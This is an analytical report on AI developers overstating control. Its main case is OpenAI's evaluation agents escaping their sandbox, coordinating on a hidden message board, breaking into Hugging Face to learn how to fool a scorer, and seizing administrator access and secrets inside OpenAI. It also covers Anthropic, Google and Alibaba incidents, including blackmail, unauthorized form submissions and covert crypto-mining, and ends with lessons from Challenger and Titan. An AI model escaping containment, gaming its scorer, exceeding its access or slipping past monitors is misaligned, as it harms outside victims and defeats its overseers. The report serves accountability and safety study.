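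OpenAI's investigators also discovered that on 26 May agents had used other people's accounts to create pages on Hugging Face's site. They found no evidence linking this to the break-in that Hugging Face later announced, but it was a trespass against the same company more than six weeks earlier.

### The alert of 27 June

On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity in OpenAI's research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using the software service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

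Here the first part of control had failed and the second had worked. Somebody had the chance to stop the agents and judged it unnecessary. OpenAI does not say why. A charitable guess is that ExploitGym tells agents to attack software, so an alert that would be alarming elsewhere can look like a normal part of the test. But the test gives each agent a particular target, and OpenAI's own software service was not one of those targets.

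The day before the alert, agents had gained administrator powers over the service. The on-call staff may not have known this, since OpenAI describes it as a finding of its later investigation. The agents kept those powers for more than a week.

The shorter of OpenAI's two accounts omits the alert, skipping from the sighting in late May to the outage in July. Anyone who read only that version would think the warning had reached staff once rather than twice.

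### The outage and the restart

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the software service crashed it. The next day, responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and built a new copy. They also reported the flaw to JFrog, the software's maker. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

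Rebuilding the service happened to erase the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not know that the board existed or that communication between the agents mattered. They treated the event as a break-in through faulty software and fixed the fault. If they had known that agents had been sharing discoveries for weeks and had already been on the internet, they would have had good reason to ask whether the agents would find another way out. The leaders' lack of knowledge is the best evidence that poor communication contributed to the incident.

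However, the leaders did know that agents that were supposed to be in a sandbox had taken over one of the company's own services. One flaw in the sandbox was a reason to suspect others, especially because the agents' task was to find flaws. OpenAI repaired the flaw it knew about and restarted the evaluations two days after opening a security incident. It has since promised clearer rules on who can approve a restart, which suggests that the rules were unclear in July.

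The new limits held briefly. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents were back on the internet. Later that day they set up a new message board.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems by combining previously unknown flaws in shared software with login details that other people had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on 41 of the company's servers and copied four private collections of code. METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

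The agents were trying to cheat. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% came from this group. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained those answers. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

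OpenAI did not notice this while it was happening. The monitors that read its agents' reasoning covered most of its internal coding work and many of its training runs, but not these evaluations. OpenAI had given some of its models most capable of hacking weaker safeguards than its customers' models and less monitoring than its coding assistants. These choices make sense only if the sandbox can be trusted. OpenAI's belief that it had control seems to have changed what it did, and the argument about overstated control depends on such beliefs having that effect.

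OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible but may overstate how well they would have performed, because in its review the company used what it learned from the incident to make them better at spotting this behaviour. Detection might not have been enough anyway, since an alert on 27 June had reached people who correctly identified the activity, and the run still continued.

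Hugging Face contained the intrusion itself. According to Reuters reporting in Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), OpenAI did not notice the attack until well afterward, when someone had already alerted the FBI. METR found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons it could not determine. Neither event resulted from a decision by OpenAI to stop the attack.

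Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attacker had affected OpenAI's data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that a similar attack might target a bank or a hospital. A victim with weaker security than Hugging Face might not have stopped the agents so soon.

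### Five and a half hours on 19 July

After the attack on Hugging Face, agents turned to OpenAI's own network. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual activity there. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37.

In those five and a half hours, agents gained full administrator access to a research cluster, a group of linked computers. They also read 956 stored passwords, keys and similar secrets, including some that belonged to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. These agents ran on a different research model from the one that led the attack on Hugging Face, but they used material the earlier agents had left behind.

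The alert arrived at about 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. The response might have been quick enough against a human intruder, but OpenAI noticed and stopped these agents too late to keep them out of its systems. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them during its own response. The two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident, and OpenAI announced its role the next day.

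Shutting everything down took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving this family of research models had stopped, but they later found another version of the model and shut it down on 29 July.

### California's lawsuit

In July, OpenAI promised a review by the company and outside advisers, overseen by its Safety and Security Committee (Fortune, 2026). The Iowa Attorney General, leading a coalition of 15 states, asked OpenAI to preserve its records and protect whistleblowers. On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena over what it called a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". California opened a formal investigation the same month and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation,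 Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on general laws that were not written for AI. The state's new law on frontier AI did not require OpenAI to report the attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

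California is suing OpenAI on two grounds. One is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bars companies from unfair and unlawful business practices. The other is public nuisance. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Bonta argues that OpenAI is a nuisance because its conduct could put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk.

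The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards by saying that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, while the company gave these assurances, it removed protections from those models, broke its own policies, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The state makes these allegations "based on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that it thinks they are true but does not claim direct knowledge.

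OpenAI's published timeline shows that staff saw signs of escape in May and June and that the evaluations ran with fewer safeguards. It does not show what OpenAI had promised the public or which internal policies it broke.

The complaint also implies that OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. OpenAI maintains that its own security tool raised an alert on 19 July, before the two companies exchanged information. These accounts are partly compatible, because the tool had detected activity inside OpenAI's network, but OpenAI needed information from Hugging Face to confirm the link with the earlier attack.

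According to the state, OpenAI has admitted to investigators that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. Without those details, the number is hard to interpret, because it could include an agent that briefly opened a forbidden website as well as one that broke into a company. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack an outlier, the product of a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". An attack on that scale may be rare, but OpenAI has lost control of its agents many times if the state's figure is right.

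Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "an absolutely wild incident" and discussed what was surprising about it. Both descriptions can be fair. Few people would have predicted that hundreds of agents would organise themselves to fool a scorer, but after the events of May and June it was much easier to predict that some of them would get out again.

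California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. It is also seeking repayment of money that people and organisations lost, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court might count violations differently, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter far more than the penalties.

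OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. It denied being uncooperative and promised to keep working with Bonta's office. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

OpenAI is right that other labs have also had trouble containing their agents. Anthropic's models also broke into outside organisations during tests, and Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their testing environments. These problems make it harder to argue that OpenAI was unusually careless in building its sandbox, but they do not excuse what OpenAI did after its staff had seen agents outside it. They also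 undermine any company's assurance that such testing is under strict control.

### Poor communication or overconfidence?

OpenAI itself puts much of the blame on communication. It admits to weaknesses in how it responded to early warnings and passed them on. Its technical report adds that this kind of agent behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety and security incidents, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams. OpenAI's two accounts differ slightly on how much staff should have understood. The technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the shorter account says they "should have".

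If every message had got through, the leaders would have known what the on-call staff knew on 27 June. But the on-call staff had that information and still thought the run could continue. When the leaders approved the restart, they also knew about the takeover of the software service, which might or might not have made them more cautious.

If communication had been just as poor but staff had doubted the sandbox, they would have had a reason to run their monitors on ExploitGym and to stop the run on 27 June until they understood what the agents were doing. Those doubts would probably have prevented the attack, while better communication alone might not have. On this comparison, overconfidence explains more of what happened than poor communication does, although poor communication explains much of the decision to restart.

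The two are also connected, because a company that trusts its sandbox has little reason to plan for an escape. OpenAI had a plan for AI safety incidents before July but only afterwards set out to define which kinds of agent behaviour staff must escalate and who may order a stop. It could still act on a warning that its staff recognised as serious, as its pause of the long-horizon model shows.

The kind of overstatement seems to have changed over time. Before late May, it looks like honest error, because OpenAI had tested the sandbox and the agents found flaws that nobody had known about. By 27 June, wishful thinking better describes at least the decision to let the run continue. That label assumes the people involved wanted the run to go on, but they may have misread what they saw. Bonta blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, but OpenAI's timeline records staff decisions without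 giving the reasons for them.

OpenAI's accounts do not show that the company knowingly made false statements. Some employees knew from late May that agents had been online without permission. To show that the company lied, the state would have to establish that the people who assured the public that testing was under control knew this too. A company can mislead the public without any employee lying if the people who write its assurances never hear from the people who watch its agents. Internal messages from May and June could show whether that happened here. The state says OpenAI has so far given outsiders only a few dozen messages, with parts blacked out.

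## Do AI developers in general overstate their control?

Several AI developers have overstated their control, though nobody can say how often this happens. Anthropic and Google both ran hacking tests in 2026 in which a model that was supposed to be offline reached the internet and broke into real companies. In 2025, xAI announced an improvement to its chatbot days before the chatbot began praising Hitler. Showing overstatement requires comparing a failure with what the developer believed or claimed beforehand, because the developer may have expected the failure. Anthropic provides the most material for this comparison, largely because it has published so much about its own mistakes.

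### Anthropic's account of its own tests

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Anthropic had incorrectly told the models that they had no internet access, and it reasoned that they therefore mistook real systems for part of the exercise. It was cautiously optimistic, partly because its newest model had stopped attacking once it realised the target was real.

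Six weeks later Anthropic withdrew much of this explanation and concluded, in a longer assessment, that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as a simulation. When researchers reran the newest model from several points in its attack, it kept going in most reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. They also tested Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious program to PyPI, the public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems had installed the program, and the model had used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Stronger hints that the environment was real made little difference to what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

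Anthropic now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. The July overstatement was mild, since the company had warned against drawing conclusions from three cases, and it published the correction itself. But the correction matters for anyone relying on Anthropic's assurances, because fixing a model that explains away evidence is not as simple as closing an open network connection, which a company can do in an afternoon.

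The number of incidents also changed. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, and the earliest incident it found was from April. In August, while gathering files for METR, staff found transcripts that the search had missed. These included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it could not abort its task. The company then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

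In February 2026, between the January attack and its discovery, Anthropic reported on its alignment tests of Opus 4.6. The model behaved somewhat better when it suspected a test, but Anthropic said, in a passage quoted by the brokerage Upstox, that it did not think this was "preventing us from learning about important alignment issues". The company already had the transcript of the attack in its files, but nobody had read it. Since that is why the attack went unnoticed, the February statement may still be literally true. But most readers would have taken it to mean that Anthropic knew about the model's important faults.

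Audits before release did not show that Anthropic's models might behave this badly. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the wider problem that tests before release do not reliably predict how a system will behave in use. Anthropic has since built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. In it, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models were willing to in roughly 30%.

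The company also checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the original incidents. The monitors that can block actions in real time caught them reliably, but those that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because they relied on the model's mistaken reasoning that the environment was simulated.

Another gap was in safeguards against misuse. In May 2025, Anthropic began releasing models with filters meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on the company's human feedback platforms until April 2026, so for eleven months they did not cover everyone outside the company. Roughly 50,000 people had access through those platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal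 use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, which removed some of the evidence that might have revealed the failure.

Some of Anthropic's reassurances have held up better. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. The incidents of 2026 do not contradict that estimate, because they harmed a small number of organisations and involved newer models.

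News coverage can also make a claim sound stronger than it was. After Anthropic's models resorted to blackmail in some experiments, Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reported that the company claimed to have fully removed such behaviour from newer models. A post on Anthropic's research blog makes a more limited claim of substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. It then describes other failures, including an agent that altered records and one that hid a change to a program. Success on one test is weak evidence that a whole type of behaviour has gone.

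### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July 2026, a small Anthropic model called Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing an exercise in which it invented and carried out tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a killing. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached the police.

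The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the police criticised the company for taking two months to report it. Anthropic seems to have been unaware of the problem for most of that time. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites TechCrunch reporting that the company took more than two months to discover the tip. If so, it told the police within about three weeks of finding out.

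Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers incidents found in a review that began in July. Claude had submitted forms it should not have, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data protected by a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier break-ins, which seems fair given what is known about the harm.

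The delay in noticing the false tip is more worrying than the harm. On 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most internal use of its frontier agents. The tip was then six weeks old, and by TechCrunch's timeline nobody at the company had noticed it. Haiku 4.5 may have fallen outside the new monitoring because it was small and no longer new. If so, the announcement was accurate but would have led an outsider to overestimate what Anthropic could see.

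Anthropic's confidence appears to have fallen as evidence accumulated. It had previously argued that there was no immediate need to pause for safety reasons as long as its guardrails were followed, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It then paused some training while it added real-time monitoring and strengthened its sandboxes. In October, according to Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026), it cut off live web access for all its internal tests, even though this makes some of them less realistic.

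### Google and a shared contractor

Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May 2026, during a test run by Irregular, a firm that evaluates AI models. Gemini's task was to retrieve information from a fictional company, but a real company had the same name. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that the model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. Irregular had not intended Gemini to have internet access.

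Irregular told the AI companies involved about the break-ins in late July. Google confirmed them publicly on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. Google said it had stayed silent because it did not regard the episode as an example of misalignment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Verge. It called the episode "mistaken identity" and stressed that the model stopped each time it detected that it had reached a real company. Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, said that "the model acted appropriately".

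Google may be right about that, but Anthropic's experience is a reason for caution. One of Anthropic's models also stopped on its own, which encouraged the company until it reran the episode. Three good outcomes do not show that Gemini would usually stop. Google's explanation is also incomplete, because even a well-meaning model would still have been outside the limits the test was supposed to impose.

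Irregular had also run the tests in which Anthropic's models broke into outside systems, and Sabin reports similar incidents involving OpenAI and Meta. The four companies shared a contractor, and Irregular says the same security issues were behind the incidents, so counting them as four independent signs of overconfidence would be misleading. A source told Axios that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on how the tests should run or what safeguards they needed. In each case, the company relied on an arrangement it had not checked well enough. The earlier calculation about correlated mistakes applies here, because four developers with one contractor may have little more protection than a single developer.

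*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by a team linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba about training an agent called ROME, describes the team's sandboxes as secure. It also recounts how a cloud firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, which the researchers eventually traced to the agent. Without being asked, the agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used some of the team's chips to mine cryptocurrency. The firewall was a second line of defence, and without it the researchers might have taken much longer to find the problem.

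### Grok in July 2025

Elon Musk wanted Grok to seek the truth. On 4 July 2025 he announced that xAI had improved it "significantly" and that users should notice a difference. Four days later, Grok's "MechaHitler" posts appeared on X, Musk's social network.

According to MIRI, Musk admitted that Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated". The chatbot sometimes answered as if it were Musk, which xAI did not want, and the company eventually told it not to look up what Musk, xAI or Grok had said on controversial subjects. MIRI selected these examples to argue that developers have little control over AI, but Musk made the admissions himself.

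Musk blamed Grok's misbehavior on the underlying model, but xAI later apologized publicly and blamed a code change outside the model, which it said had been live for 16 hours. Both may have contributed, but they need different fixes. If xAI's leaders could not agree on why Grok had misbehaved, they were in a weak position to promise that it would not do so again.

Grok's failure was easier to notice than Anthropic's or Google's because the chatbot posted in public. Users spotted it within hours, while the January attack by Claude Opus 4.6 went unnoticed in a transcript for months. Public exposure can force a developer to correct its overconfidence about a chatbot's public remarks fairly quickly.

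### What developers admit

AI developers often say that they cannot guarantee control over future systems. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have signed a statement acknowledging a risk of extinction from AI, and MIRI notes that the three companies have since voiced support for a coordinated halt to the AI race. *Google DeepMind Admits Large-Scale AI Agent Deployment Is Unsafe Today* (Montti, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a senior Google DeepMind scientist, discussing AI agents on the web, said that any system at scale will naturally fail. Gemini had broken into the three companies the month before, though Irregular had not yet notified the developers.

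Developers also disclose failures that outsiders would probably never have found. Anthropic could at first reach only two victims of its models' break-ins, and neither had noticed them. The company published a transcript of the Mythos 5 attack and gave METR access to its staff and records. In September, OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour and held back a new model that had done poorly in alignment tests. Companies determined to look infallible would not do this. Some of the disclosures came only after another company had made its own or a journalist had asked, but a dishonest company could have kept quiet even then.

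A developer can honestly say that it will have failures and still be very confident about each particular case. Suppose a company has 100 test environments and is 99% sure that each one is sealed. If its estimates are right and the faults are independent, it should expect one environment to be open on average, and there is a 63% chance that at least one is.

What such a company does about the failure it expects is better evidence of whether it is overconfident than a single failure, which would not prove overconfidence. A company that took the 63% seriously would test its environments before each run and watch for escapes during the run. Anthropic is cautious in general, but it was not cautious enough here. It has admitted that it largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment itself.

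Developers had a warning of this risk in 2024, when OpenAI gave its o1 model a hacking challenge in which one of the target machines failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test software, got into the program hosting the test and copied the answer from there. OpenAI reported the incident itself, and MIRI cites it. Nearly two years later, Anthropic and Google were still running hacking exercises in which a model that could not reach its target might find a way out of the test environment.

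The mismatch also has practical causes. The people who write about the dangers of superintelligence may never see the network settings for a routine test. A company can warn about future systems with little disruption to its current work, and the warnings may even make its technology sound impressive. But if staff doubt this week's test environment, someone has to delay the test.

### Experiments on control and confidence

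The phrase "illusion of control" comes from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who published a series of experiments in 1975. In one, people bought $1 lottery tickets. Some chose their ticket, while others were given one. Before the draw, Langer's team asked how much they would sell it for. Those who had chosen asked for $8.67 on average and the others for $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning. In another experiment, people bet on who would draw the higher card. They bet about 16 cents a round against a nervous, badly dressed opponent and about 11 cents against a confident one, even though the opponent's appearance and manner couldn't affect the draw.

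In 2021, Klusowski, Small and Simmons challenged Langer's interpretation with 17 experiments involving 10,825 participants. They found that choosing rarely made people feel more likely to win unless it really did improve their chances. When choosing did seem to have this effect, it was because some people already believed that certain tickets were luckier. A person might also want more money for a chosen ticket simply because they would regret selling a winner.

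Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011) varied how much control people had over a task. People with little control overestimated it, as Langer would have predicted, but people with a lot of control underestimated it. AI developers have considerable control over some things, such as which chips a model runs on, and much less over others, such as what it will do in an unfamiliar situation. If the result applies to developers, they would overestimate mainly their control over the model's behaviour.

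Researchers who study calibration compare how likely people say events are with how often those events happen. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives many events a 70% chance will see about 70% of them happen. Weather forecasters come close when they predict rain, but experts in other fields often do much worse. When the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 specialists in politics and economics, events they had called impossible happened about 15% of the time.

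Engineers have made similar mistakes about physical structures. In the 1970s, Hynes and Vanmarcke asked seven leading geotechnical engineers to predict how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it gave way. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the ranges did. If their errors were independent, seven well-calibrated experts would have had less than a 1% chance of all missing. But the engineers were all judging the same embankment, so their errors were probably related, and the study is weaker evidence about engineers in general than that figure implies.

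None of these people worked in an AI laboratory, and lottery players had little reason to think hard about their answers. The importance of feedback is the finding that applies best to AI developers. Weather forecasters learn the next day whether it rained. AI researchers find out similarly quickly whether a model can solve a maths problem, and they may be well calibrated about that. But they get no such feedback when a sandbox fails without any visible sign. Anthropic's staff could have run hacking tests for months, seen no problems and become more confident, while some of the models were online.

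Surveys show that AI researchers disagree about control. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, between 38% and 51%, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts found two broad groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Overall, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as their own survival. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. That might mean that people are more confident when they don't know the arguments, or simply that people who aren't worried don't read about the subject.

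These surveys mostly concern the distant future and include many people who do not work for a frontier developer. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. The signatories were concerned about the industry, but they could still think their own team's sandbox was secure. It would be more informative to ask staff how likely each planned test is to stay within its limits, and then compare their answers with the results.

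### Why known incidents cannot give a rate

An incident becomes public only if somebody looks for it, recognises it and discloses it. Each step failed at least once in 2026. Anthropic's first search missed the January attack, OpenAI's on-call staff saw agents outside their limits and let the run continue, and Google said nothing publicly for weeks after Irregular's warning. Other incidents probably remain undiscovered.

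Publicity also biases the evidence in the other direction, against developers, because sandboxes that work and cautious claims that turn out to be correct do not make the news. A list of notorious failures could make developers look reckless even if nearly all their judgements were sound.

The companies that search hardest for incidents may look worst. This comparison relies heavily on Anthropic because it examined hundreds of millions of transcripts and published the results. A developer that kept no transcripts would have no incidents to disclose, so ranking companies by the number they disclosed would reward those that didn't look.

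Even when the total number of tests is known, the rate of misconduct depends heavily on which tests are counted. Anthropic's July review found six runs with break-ins among 141,006, or about 0.004%. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That rate is about 5,000 times as high as the one in Anthropic's review. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as it normally did then, whereas most of Anthropic's runs may never have been online. The institute and Anthropic also counted different kinds of misconduct.

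Neither percentage measures how often developers overstate their control. To measure that, someone would have to record every claim developers made before each test or release, including those that proved correct, and have outside reviewers check the results. The institute's experience suggests that the reviewers' work would need checking too. The institute has since stopped leaving internet access on by default.

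## What do other dangerous industries show about leaders who overstated safety?

Leaders in spaceflight, deep-sea tourism, aviation and nuclear power have all overstated how safe their machines were, and official inquiries have reconstructed how it happened. The findings also complicate the case for oversight, because three of the four industries already had overseers, who failed largely because they depended on the people they were checking.

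### The shuttle's odds of failure

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped past the O-rings, the rubber seals between sections of a booster rocket. The physicist Richard Feynman wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report, that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

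The managers had better evidence available. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that great care might bring a mature rocket's failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people, and argued that because the shuttle had a crew, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the chance was that high or ought to be.

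The shuttle flew 135 missions, and 14 people died in two accidents, according to The Planetary Society's *Space Shuttle, the World’s First Reusable Spacecraft*. The chance of losing at least two shuttles in that many flights would have been about one in a million by the managers' figure and 39% by the engineers'.

Even the engineers were probably too optimistic about the early flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used 30 years of experience to recalculate the risk at earlier dates, and found that it hardly fell over the first 25 flights. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reports Hamlin's estimate for the first flight as about 1 in 12. If the risk had stayed at that level, NASA would have had only a 12% chance of completing the 24 flights before *Challenger*'s last without a loss.

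Hamlin's figure draws on what the two accidents revealed, so nobody could have produced it in 1981. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that a detailed analysis just before the *Challenger* disaster, using only what people knew then, would have put the risk at about a fifth of its true level. A careful, honest analyst would therefore have understated the risk by a factor of about five, far less than the managers, who understated it by a factor of thousands.

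Engineers disagreed with one another as well as with managers. When Feynman asked about the shuttle's main engines, engineers at the company that made them estimated the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000. NASA's own engineers said 1 in 300. An independent engineer, who had the least stake in the engines, thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

### Warnings that came to seem normal

On earlier shuttle flights, hot gas had eroded the O-rings, which were not designed to erode, in one case by a third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when it was cut as deep as its full radius, so officials said there was a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. The bridge has no safety factor, even though it still stands, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all.

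In the hours before Challenger's launch, engineers at the booster maker Morton Thiokol advised against flying below 53°F. The company's managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that the sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the decision expecting to find misconduct. She instead found that NASA had followed its own procedures. The engineers kept making repairs and the shuttle kept coming back, so they came to regard the O-ring erosion as an acceptable risk, a process Vaughan called "the normalization of deviance".

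The warnings looked weaker at the time than they do now. Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that a flight with damage was often followed by one with less damage or none, which suggested that the latest repair had worked. Some damage happened in such unusual conditions that nobody expected it again. Eventually damage became so common that it seemed to be part of how the machine worked.

People throughout NASA knew about the erosion, and Vaughan does not think anyone hid it. But senior reviewers relied on the project teams' analysis, so each review repeated the teams' judgement with more authority. NASA's internal safety staff were funded by the organisation they were checking and could not run their own tests. An independent outside safety panel inspected too rarely. OpenAI has blamed the Hugging Face attack partly on poor communication, but NASA's experience suggests that better communication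 achieves little if the people who receive a warning have already agreed that the problem is harmless.

After the disaster, the presidential commission told NASA to set up an independent safety office with direct authority over all its safety staff. NASA set up the office, but the safety staff at each space centre still reported to that centre's director and were funded by the activities they oversaw. Budget cuts later reduced the number of safety staff. In 2003 a piece of foam from the fuel tank hit the wing of the shuttle *Columbia* during launch, and the shuttle broke apart on its return, killing another seven people. Foam had been coming loose for years, and a few days after the accident the shuttle programme's manager held up a piece and said, "We were comfortable with it." Vaughan cautions that any accidents the reforms prevented are invisible in hindsight, so the loss of *Columbia*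 does not prove they achieved nothing.

Feynman did find one group at NASA that had kept its standards, a separate team that tested the shuttle's flight software as a suspicious customer would. The team treated any error that had survived to that stage as serious and traced its source, and it had found only about six in all the shuttle's programming. It worked within the shuttle programme, which is evidence that a checker can be internal if it is truly independent. But its success also made the tests seem unnecessary so late in the shuttle's history, and managers had suggested cutting them.

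### The *Titan* submersible

OceanGate took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in a submersible called *Titan*. On 18 June 2023 *Titan* imploded more than 3,300 metres down, killing OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush, who was piloting it, and four others. The US Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) found that no government or recognised certification body had registered, inspected or certified the vessel. OceanGate had used intimidation, its good reputation and allowances meant for scientific work to avoid regulators' scrutiny, and it called its passengers "mission specialists".

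OceanGate never established how strong *Titan*'s carbon-fibre hull was. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) concluded that the company had not tested it adequately. OceanGate relied instead on sensors that detected cracking sounds and measured strain during dives. The hull's layers probably began to separate after dive 80, in 2022. The sensors recorded a change, but OceanGate misread the data and kept diving until the hull failed on dive 88. Rush was the person who most wanted the dives to continue, yet according to The Jerusalem Post, he had set all the alert thresholds and refused to install an audible alarm.

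Rush's staff did object. David Lochridge, the director of marine operations, testified that he was fired after raising concerns about the hull. In 2018 the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, received a whistleblower's complaint about OceanGate but did not investigate in time or coordinate properly with the Coast Guard. The Coast Guard thinks early action might have led OceanGate to follow the rules or give up its plans. Whistleblower protection laws do little good if the agency receiving complaints is slow to act.

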